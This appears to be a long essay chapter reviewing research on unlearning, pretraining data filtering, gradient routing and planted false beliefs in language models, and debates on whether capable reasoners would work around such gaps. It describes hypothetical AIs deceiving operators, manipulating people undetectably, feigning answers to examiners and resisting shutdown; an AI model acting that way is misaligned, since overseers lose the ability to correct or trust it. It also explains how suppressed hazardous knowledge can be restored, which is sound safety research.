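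Another of their experiments comes close to the result that Soligo, Turner and colleagues had needed a penalty to achieve. A model trained on risky financial advice misbehaved on every kind of prompt. After the researchers added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instructions and answers, it misbehaved only when the trigger was present. The trigger, not the subject, determined when the model misbehaved, but the researchers used no term in the training objective to make it behave well elsewhere.

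This weakens the argument that narrow faults must be designed because they are hard to make. Developers nearly always mix data from many sources, and the mixture can supply the contrast without anyone intending it. Clarke and colleagues give a plausible example. Companies sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, its subject could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The finished model might then show the trait only in that subject. Checking each dataset separately might miss the problem, because the trait might appear only after the data are mixed.

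Pinker and Kruel's point about testing is a good answer if the whole assigned task is the trigger. It is much weaker if the trigger is a small feature of some requests, such as a Python template or an unusual phrase in the instructions, because a tester must first think to check for that feature. We don't know how often ordinary training creates such triggers. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and an image classifier, and they built the faulty data themselves.

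## Can one ability be left out or removed without harming the rest?

A password-locked model still has the ability it hides, and training on a handful of examples will often bring it back. A developer who wants a model that can't help anyone build a biological weapon needs a stronger method. The developer can leave the relevant texts out of the training data, or include them but steer what the model learns from them into a small part of the network and later delete that part. A third option is to train the model as usual and try to remove the ability afterward, which researchers call unlearning.

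With any of these methods, the ability may remain, other abilities may be lost along with it, or a little further training may restore it. Quick recovery is a bad sign even if nobody plans to retrain the model, because it suggests that the ability was only hidden.

### Suppressed or gone?

Unlearning is cheap, since it needs only a finished model and a modest collection of texts on the unwanted subject. One simple recipe runs training backwards on those texts. Where ordinary training lowers the loss on every text, this recipe lowers

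$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the unwanted texts and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on everything else. Because of the minus sign, the model gains by predicting the unwanted texts badly. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of thirteen unlearning methods, warns that changing the weights in this way can do catastrophic damage to a model's general ability. Methods that leave the weights alone, and interfere with the model's activity or output while it runs, spare the other abilities but may only hide the knowledge.

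Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the field a common test, *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose 3,668 multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They also proposed RMU, which retrains a model so that texts on the unwanted subject push its internal activity in a random direction, while other texts affect it as before. Scores on the benchmark need careful interpretation, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

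A model's score can also fall a long way while the knowledge remains in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. It shouldn't have helped if the information had been removed from the weights.

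Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of this kind give the model a lot of new information, so what looks like remembering may be learning. Deeb and Roger's separate sets of facts largely answer this objection, if the sets really are unrelated. A result from O'Brien and colleagues is harder to attribute to new learning. They retrained models on general Wikipedia text instead of biology papers, and circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal activity much as RMU does, soon stopped working. The Wikipedia text had little to do with viruses and could hardly have taught the models virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

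*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed why it is so hard to tell from a model's behavior whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. By any ordinary test, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic when they made a model that could multiply and divide copy one that could only add and subtract.

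This suggested a remedy based on distillation, which means training one network to copy another's outputs. Companies already use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability by ordinary unlearning, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network. The new network learned from outputs that didn't show the old one's knowledge of Korean. In some of the experiments, the new network was nearly as slow to relearn as a model that had never seen the unwanted texts.

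Starting afresh is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old network part of the way and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, relearning gets slower, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest, the method produced a network that resisted relearning as much as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computing.

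Siddiqui et al. (2025) help to explain this in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They could predict how well an unlearned model would resist relearning partly from how far its weights were from the original ones. A short round of unlearning tends to leave the weights near the original ones, whereas a fresh network starts far from them.

The harm to other abilities varied considerably. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that trains the model towards evenly spread guesses did better on both counts, with 80% and 1.3%. When Lee and colleagues applied their partial damage and repair to Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, its average score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by 4.88%. They attribute the drop to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as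 much text as the original training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with a longer repair.

### Leaving the texts out

Filtering the training data should have a more lasting effect than unlearning, because the model never learns the material in the first place. But it is hard to find the right texts among hundreds of millions. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of telltale biological terms. Their strict filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version also dropped them for most of the training, but in the last stage it used a small language model to recheck them and restored some. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

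O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The model trained on unfiltered data answered about half of the benchmark's biology questions correctly. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored slightly higher than the models that had undergone circuit breaking. The team saw no loss from filtering on unrelated tests.

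The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to retraining, which lasted through 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment) on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added to finished models, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much for someone already equipped to run a hundred. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the texts, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

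Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared was

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

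Scores for prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model was weak to begin with, so it is hard to say how the same filter would affect a strong one. The study also didn't test retraining. The classifier that best spotted harmful documents in a trial on artificial examples was no help with real ones, and a filter that used it as a second check slightly raised the harmful score.

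Both studies dropped whole documents, which also discards harmless text. An article about genetically modified crops, for example, may be harmless apart from one sentence on vaccines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore replaced individual tokens with blanks. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

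The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the damage by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead of tokens. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. A filtered model might still answer health questions, but with false statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

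Retraining was harder too. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to bring the largest model back to normal after removing tokens as they did after RMU. After dropping whole documents, they needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU. The token-filtered model could also tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered one. After some training in refusal, it declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary requests.

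Filtering depends on labels that are never perfect. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. Setting a filter to remove anything faintly suspicious also makes the model worse at everything else. Filtering worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford worry that this could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

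### Weights set aside for deletion

Controlling where in the network learning happens makes missed texts less harmful. Normally each training text can adjust every weight, by amounts calculated from the gradient. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used each text's subject to determine which adjustments take effect, so that knowledge of one subject collects in weights chosen beforehand.

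They first tried this on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, which they wanted to make bad at stories about forests and trees. They added neurons, routed the learning from forest stories into them, deleted them, and then briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the ability harder to restore by retraining than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing worked better than filtering, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

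In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus" and "genome". The deletion at first hurt performance on general text about as much as on virology. After a short repair and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss was 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. The virology loss was still 0.171 higher when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

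Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and called it selective gradient masking. Suppose the unwanted subject is biology. Before training, they reserve a small share of each layer for it. They then treat each text according to its label:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
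| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

With the first kind of text, the procedure computes all the adjustments as usual, then sets those for the unreserved weights to zero. With the second kind, it trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so the rest keeps working when the researchers permanently set those weights to zero at the end.

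If the classifier misses an article about frogs under ordinary filtering, the article teaches the whole network some biology. Under masking, the reserved weights have already learned a lot of biology from labelled articles, so they contribute heavily to the prediction and receive most of the adjustment. Much of what the model learns about frogs is therefore removed along with the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues later found evidence of it in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish even with the masking switched off.

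They also measured how much leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

For filtering, the figure is 1 by definition, since every text the filter misses has its full effect on the model. Leakage also fell as the models grew, though the largest model compared had only 64 million parameters.

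A more realistic test compared all three approaches using a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles supplied 3.7% of the text. The mild filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology removed | Cost elsewhere | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
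| Mild filter | Least of the three | Slight loss in related subjects | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | More | Largest loss in related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective masking | Most | Moderate loss in related subjects; 5–6% more computing for the same general knowledge | 92 million tokens |

A model that had unlearned biology with RMU after training needed only 13 million tokens to relearn it. Selective masking therefore performed well, but unlike filtering, it doesn't free up training time for other subjects. The models were also very small and were measured by how well they predict text. A model that is worse at predicting biology articles need not be proportionately worse at doing biology.

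Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model with 800 million parameters four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its texts. The deleted knowledge was hard to restore by retraining, whereas knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed in a finished model came back almost completely. In a test where half the data had no labels, deleting a module removed more knowledge than filtering the training data did.

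As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those without the virology module fell further behind same-sized models with it, measured by the computing needed to catch up. This is encouraging, but a large model without the module is still better at virology than a small one without it. So a developer who needs to keep a model below a fixed level of skill can't rely on the widening gap.

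### Has anyone done this to a product?

At least some released models were trained on filtered data. OpenAI's documentation for a model with freely downloadable weights, quoted in Fortune (2025), says that the company filtered the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues complained that year that companies which mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. None of Anthropic's production models has the removable modules, and the company isn't sure that any ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

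Anthropic has, however, tried to hold back one skill in a general model. It had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding security flaws in software, to prevent misuse. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a post quoted by ITPro that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives partial evidence of the outcome. Opus 4.8 was tested with its safeguards off, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for inability. It did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests but remained substantially behind Mythos Preview.

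Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, judges the model much stronger than Opus 4.8 overall, with smaller gains in offensive cyber work and dangerous biology, and attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding training in those areas.

These comparisons are consistent with a successful attempt to lower one skill, but they are weak evidence that the attempt caused the gap, because Mythos Preview might be the stronger model overall. Isolating the effect of the training would require testing Opus 4.7 on the same tasks as an otherwise identical model trained without those efforts. It would also help to know how quickly a little retraining restores the missing skill.

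### Facts, skills and habits

Most of these experiments remove factual knowledge, which should be the easy case because a precise fact, for example about a virus, may appear in only a few documents. If a filter removes them all, the model has nowhere else to learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works on precise knowledge but not on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model needs no special facts to be rude. It may even need to have seen rudeness to learn to avoid it. They note that some earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text made the models easier to trick into bad behaviour.

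Skills seem to fall somewhere in between. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from the few French words in some of its English training documents. They also point out that their filter looks for text *about* medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage with no medical terms would pass the filter but could still teach a model a useful way of reasoning from symptoms to causes.

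Lee and colleagues did remove two skills, Korean and multiplication. But Korean has its own script, and the multiplication problems came from an artificial collection in which every problem was correctly labeled. Even with those labels, RMU left the model poor at addition. I would guess that whether an ability can be removed without harming the rest depends mainly on whether it has texts of its own, as the comparison with virology also suggests.

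 Virology and Korean do. Planning and persuasion turn up in nearly everything people write.

Dangerous knowledge can be contained in the same texts as ordinary knowledge. Cloud and colleagues observe that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a filter broad enough to keep a model from helping to make one might also leave it useless to biologists. They hope routing can reduce this trade-off but don't claim it can eliminate it. Anthropic likewise accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

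This gives the critics of the disaster stories some support. A machine told to make people happy would draw on almost everything ever written about people, so a gap in its training data is unlikely to leave it ignorant of happiness but brilliant at everything else. An accidental gap is easier to imagine in a narrow technical job. Suppose a company filters dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and years later another team uses the model to work on vaccines. The model might be unexpectedly weak at that task because of a decision made without vaccines in mind.

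### Giving the missing page back

A model that never read about a subject in training may still be able to answer questions about it using text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them.

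Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted the open-book questions and most other attacks. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the abstract, every defence they tested failed.

How much this matters depends on how easily a malicious user can get the missing page. If a search engine can find it, the user could read it without the model's help. Otherwise, the user has to get hold of it first. Rathi and Radford add that a model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives monitoring software much more to examine than one that answers from memory.

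O'Brien has since warned companies against treating filtering as a complete solution for models with downloadable weights, and expects that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". A model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself, a possibility raised by a reader's question about the removable modules, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. The experiments provide little evidence about this because the models were too weak to try. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models lagged behind other open models of their size. Some gaps should be hard to close by reasoning alone, such as the result of an unpredictable experiment, which a model would have to run or read about. A missing method is easier to recover than such a result if the model still has the general science from which people worked it out.

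## Would a general reasoner work around a planted gap or false belief?

The models in the removal experiments were mostly too weak to reason their way back to what they had lost. A much stronger reasoner might manage it. It might also detect a false belief its makers had planted, since it could check each belief against many others. Loosemore similarly predicted that a logical AI would notice the incoherence in its own design. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him, makes a similar argument but draws a gloomier conclusion. If strong reasoners undo what people have patched into them, they may undo safety training too.

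### A special case in arithmetic

In September 2021, in a chat with invited researchers published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky imagined a young general AI whose trainers had taught it to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts. If they then made it far more capable without retraining it, he thought it would very probably "realize" that the answer is 4, because that follows from the Peano axioms. These axioms build the whole numbers from 0 with one operation, $S$, which gives the next number. Two rules then define addition: $a + 0 = a$, and $a + S(b) = S(a + b)$. Applying them step by step gives

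$$2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.$$

A system that is good at addition in general has learned something that works like these rules, and the special case is an exception added to it. Yudkowsky expected the general method to carry over to unfamiliar problems better than the exception.

*AGI Ruin* makes the same point with the sum 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky accepted that people might train a system to give this answer on problems like those in its training, but he thought the exception was "incredibly likely to break" on new problems very different from those.

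Suppose a system that falsely believes 222 + 222 = 555 has to pack two loads of 222 apples. It might never add 222 and 222 directly, because it could count the apples or split the sum into 200 + 200 = 400 and 22 + 22 = 44, which makes 444. It could also discover the error by taking one load away from 555 and finding that 333 apples remain instead of 222, or by noticing that two equal loads always make an even number, while 555 is odd.

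If the system accepted both totals, it would have to accept that 555 = 444. Subtracting 444 from each side gives 111 = 0, and dividing by 111 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number then shows that number is 0 too. So the system can't keep the false sum without giving up most of arithmetic.

The false sum can survive in a system that never checks one answer against another. An ordinary calculator program with one extra line could return 555 for this input forever. If a system does check, its makers would have to prevent it from correcting the false sum and from undoing that protection.

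The system might also learn that 555 is the answer people want to hear. It would then tell an examiner 555 but still pack 444 apples. Its makers would have changed its answer without changing its belief, so if they were relying on the error to keep it harmless, they would have no protection.

### Is a safety rule like a false sum?

Yudkowsky was more interested in training an AI to accept correction and not to manipulate people than in arithmetic. In the 2021 chat, he imagined developers penalising every output they recognised as manipulative while the AI was too weak to fool them. In his scenario, the AI later becomes far more capable and uses its general skill at modelling people and searching for effective actions to find kinds of manipulation that nobody can detect and that the earlier penalties never covered.

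One participant replied that this depended on how deep the patch went. The participant argued that an AI would need deep patches, or a sound design from the start, to be useful on complex problems, and expected warning signs long before anything went badly wrong. Yudkowsky answered that the signs might not appear, because concealment is useful to a very capable system for the same reasons manipulation is.

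The arithmetic analogy is weaker when applied to willingness to be switched off. A system can discover that a sum is false by packing apples, but no observation can show that a final goal is false, because a final goal makes no predictions. If the orthogonality thesis holds, as Yudkowsky's side maintains, a generally intelligent system with this goal should be possible too.

He answers that a capable planner has a reason to avoid being switched off, because almost anything else it is trying to do will go better if it keeps running. The system's other aims, rather than the facts, then work against the patch. How long the patch lasts therefore depends on what those aims are and how strongly the system pursues them, which we can't infer from arithmetic.

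Yudkowsky thinks a lasting gap or false belief is possible. He has said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could write a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He doubts they will learn how before someone builds a dangerous system by easier methods.

### The basement nobody may think about

A system can have a gap in its knowledge without believing anything false. *Epistemic exclusion*, an entry from the reference site Arbital, is about whether an AI could be excellent at predicting everything except one chosen part of reality, which it neither models nor wants to model. Its example is an AI that knows nothing about what is in your basement.

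Most facts are linked to many others, and this makes the exclusion hard. Suppose there is an old freezer in the basement, and the AI has to predict next month's electricity bill, $x$, from this month's, $o$. If the two bills are connected only through what is in the basement, $b$, the best prediction is

$$P(x \mid o) = \sum_b P(x \mid b)\,P(b \mid o).$$

Training rewards the AI for getting the left side correct. The AI can do this by tracking a quantity that rises and falls with the evidence for a freezer, whatever a researcher might call that quantity. According to the entry, many naive designs would probably end up with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job.

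The entry's other example is a mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 gives 333, which shows that it isn't. Casting out nines, an old method of checking sums by adding up digits, shows the same thing, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and so 333 is divisible by 9. To keep the mathematician ignorant, someone would have to block these methods too, and they are useful for countless other numbers.

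*Epistemic exclusion* ends by conceding that people who want such a gap may not need an AI that is perfectly ignorant of one subject and predicts everything else perfectly. They usually have a practical reason for wanting the gap, such as keeping an AI from modelling human minds closely enough to manipulate them. Slightly worse electricity forecasts and a very imprecise model of the basement may be good enough.

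Human minds are a harder case than basements because people are involved in nearly everything an AI might do for them. *Failures of throttling logical information* examines ways to stop an AI from knowing too much, or thinking too hard, about certain other systems. It points out that an AI barred from thinking about anything related to humans can't do anything useful for them. Even finding something people like reveals that they would probably accept a proposal to produce it. If the AI is allowed to think about humans a little, that might be enough for disastrous manipulation.

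### Permitted steps to a forbidden plan

Nate Soares's 2023 essay "Deep Deceptiveness" describes how a system might get around a trained aversion to certain thoughts. In his story, trainers have taught a young AI to turn away from thoughts of deceiving its operators. The AI is working on a hard engineering problem, and the operators' caution slows it down. One of its general problem-solving habits is to restate a problem in abstract terms, solve that version and translate the answer back. When it applies this habit to the delay, it arrives at a plan that deceives the operators, although no step was a thought that its training had taught it to avoid.

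Soares's explanation is that deceiving the operators really would help with the task. Because this is a fact about the AI's situation, any sufficiently good method of finding out what helps is liable to discover it.

For example, suppose a company trains a purchasing agent never to consider bribery. The agent may still know that a permit is late, that the official in charge has a cousin with a consulting firm, and that companies often hire consultants. If it searches for the fastest way to get the permit approved, it could combine these facts and recommend hiring the cousin. To prevent this, the company would have to train the agent to recognise a bribe by its effect, which requires the agent to understand bribery fairly well.

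The story is invented, and Soares doesn't offer it as a measurement. It assumes that the AI searches hard for anything that speeds up its work and that the trainers have suppressed only particular thoughts. An AI that didn't want to deceive anyone would discard the plan as soon as it saw that the plan involved deception. Soares's argument that the AI would work around its training is therefore much more convincing if the training only blocks thoughts about deception than if it produces a real aversion to deception.

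### Is generality all or nothing?

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the most extreme reason to think gaps won't last. It holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. On this view, a general AI's ability to deceive and its ability to design nanotechnology are in some sense the same, so people can't remove the first and leave the second, any more than they can build a general AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. The paper concludes that the only hope is to make the AI not want to do harm.

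The essay supports this with a comparison to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough memory and time. A machine that falls just short of this is permanently more limited than one that has it. The essay argues that people can form a mental model of any mathematical object, and therefore of any environment. It argues that an AI acting in a world much bigger than its own mind needs the same ability, because it can't know in advance which new concepts it will need, and that an AI with this ability can understand any subject.

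Critics replied that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which ordinary computers passed decades ago without becoming good at much. The essay's defence was that a system also needs a way to use its new concepts in planning. With that requirement added, the comparison with computation no longer shows that the ability is all or nothing, because a system might plan well with some concepts and badly with others.

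Another reader suggested a different mathematical picture, the sum

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r},$$

which is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when $r$ is 0.9 and 100 when $r$ is 0.99. A steady rise in $r$ produces slow growth and then very fast growth. If abilities behaved this way, a sudden leap in AI would look like the crossing of a threshold even though the underlying improvement had been gradual.

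In a third objection, one critic took mathematicians' higher-than-average scores on tests of autistic traits as a sign that technical and social skill don't always go together in people. The scores show a difference of degree, not the absence of an ability, but a large enough difference may be sufficient for a safety measure.

The essay also described language models as a vast stock of ready-made methods. For example, if a prompt defines the nonsense word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, the model fits the new word into a familiar pattern and answers 2. The essay predicted that systems of this kind would produce no useful research. Language models now produce new mathematics, though they still make odd mistakes with simple pictures. Either they have crossed the threshold and still have gaps, or original research doesn't require crossing it. In both cases, the binary view is much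 weaker than it was.

Yudkowsky himself took a less absolute view in the 2021 chat. He granted that an AI could in principle be superhuman at engineering proteins and tiny machines but worse than a person at manipulating people, because its makers had told it to give manipulation little thought. He doubted that anyone would get this kind of selective incompetence by default.

### Many narrow services instead of one mind

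Eric Drexler's 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence" questions whether very broad ability has to belong to a single reasoner. Drexler describes a future in which companies offer AI services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One translates, another designs circuits, and others develop new services when people need them. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them pursuing goals in the world at large.

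Gaps are easy to make in such an arrangement. If nobody connects the protein-design service to a service that models people, it can't draw on that skill. Engineers enforce the boundary from outside, by controlling what each program receives and what it may do. Drexler also allowed for services that know a lot, pointing out that a translation system can use broad knowledge of the world and still only translate.

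Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who joined the 2021 chat under his own name, took a similar view. He argued that none of the valuable, well-specified tasks people want from AI, such as designing proteins, require unsafe behaviour, and that hardware could be built to run only programs mathematically proven to stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem would state. Engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but those proofs don't show what the network is trying to do. Yudkowsky agreed that the good kinds of thinking probably don't require the bad kinds in principle, but he worried that whatever general structure produces a lot of the good kind will also produce the bad.

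So far, the industry has built models differently from how Drexler pictured. Companies train one large network to translate, write code, prove theorems and hold conversations, because that works well and saves them from building each skill separately. They can still offer the network as many narrow services by limiting its tools, its time and the information it sees. But every service then contains all the network's skills, and a mistake in the permissions exposes all of them. Drexler's boundaries are still useful for controlling what a system can reach, but they don't control what it could work out.

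Also in 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in "Thoughts on Human Models" that researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people. One reason is that if an AI designs a bridge without knowing what inspectors like, their approval is independent evidence that the bridge is good, whereas an AI that models the inspectors may produce whatever they approve of. Another is that a small error could be enough to make an AI that represents human values in detail aim at something terrible. The model that wrote obscene fiction after its reward changed sign is a mild example, since it learned exactly what to write from the labellers' judgements.

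Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that an AI without human models would be hard to build and might not be useful enough. Information about people also gets in indirectly, for instance through the choice of training examples or the scores people give. This problem is especially serious for language models, which are first trained to predict what people write. Avoiding human models would probably mean starting from something other than human text, such as physical simulations or formal mathematics. For now, their proposal suits narrow scientific tools better than chatbots.

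### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Experiments on trained models give less dramatic results than either side's thought experiments. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for changing a single fact in a trained language model. To find where the model seemed to look up facts about a subject, they disrupted its internal activity and tested which parts they had to restore to recover the right answer. They then changed the weights in one layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

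Their method treats the layer as a table $W$ that turns a key $k$, the internal pattern for a subject, into a value $v$ that holds facts about it. To attach a new value $v^*$ to the key $k^*$, it makes the change

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k^*},$$

where $u$ is a direction calculated to disturb other keys as little as possible. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ gives $W_{\text{new}}k^* = v^*$, so the new fact is in place. The edited model repeated the claim in new wordings, and even gave travel directions that fitted it.

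But the edit changes only the value stored under one key, the Eiffel Tower. Questions that start from the Eiffel Tower retrieve the new value, but a question about the sights of Paris starts from Paris and may still retrieve the old facts. In the arithmetic analogy, the model has learned to output 555 for 222 + 222, but the way it subtracts hasn't changed.

Roi Cohen and colleagues measured this weakness in 2023 with a test of about 5,000 edits. They looked for "ripple effects", the changes to other facts that should follow from an edit. For example, a model that learns Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Johnny's daughter Lily-Rose. The editing methods they tested often failed to produce such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than altering the weights.

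These results show that early language models could retain a planted falsehood alongside facts that contradicted it, with no apparent difficulty. This is weak evidence about stronger reasoners, because the models were old and usually had to answer without reasoning first. The contradictions may have persisted only because nothing in the test made the models compare their answers.

### Falsehoods learned from invented documents

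A model holds a planted belief more deeply if it sees the belief in many contexts. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Højmark and colleagues later used on o3, provides these contexts by training the model on many invented texts that treat a falsehood as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply models believe what they learn this way.

To measure the belief's depth, they checked whether the model used the falsehood in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it. They also asked the model to examine the belief critically, and challenged it directly. Finally, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether the planted claim looked more like claims the model takes to be true or ones it takes to be false.

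Prompting and direct edits to the weights produced only shallow beliefs by these standards. Training on documents worked much better. When the invented claim was plausible, models often used it in their reasoning, defended it when challenged and represented it much as they represent genuine knowledge. But under scrutiny, models tended to abandon claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and the probes could still distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

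The arithmetic analogy roughly predicts this. An invented detail about an obscure event is connected to few other facts, so a model can accept it with little conflict, whereas a false law of physics conflicts with thousands of them.

But a simpler explanation is that the model has read the true law so many times that a few thousand documents can't outweigh it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant one falsehood about something famous that few other facts depend on, such as who wrote a well-known novel, and another about something obscure that contradicts well-known facts after a few steps of reasoning. The obscure falsehood should be more fragile if contradictions matter most, and the famous one should be if repetition does.

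*Believe It or Not* also found that the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with an explicit warning. Training on them still changed the model's beliefs. Rewriting the documents to be more realistic had little effect on the original model's ratings, and it made Claude 4 Sonnet more likely to judge them synthetic.

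Unlike a person who knows that a newspaper is fake, a model in training can't decide to ignore a text. Training adjusts the weights to make the text more likely, whatever the model would say about it if asked. It may also make the false belief harder for the model to detect afterwards. Models trained on the documents rated texts about their planted subject as more realistic than the original model did, so they had become worse at spotting evidence that someone had misled them.

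### Do stronger reasoners do better?

The 2026 experiment on OpenAI's o3 offers some evidence from a model that reasons at length before it acts. o3 reasoned openly from the beliefs the researchers had planted. The model that guessed its leaders' views from a fictional European law even extended a planted belief to a related question, as Cohen and colleagues had hoped edited models would.

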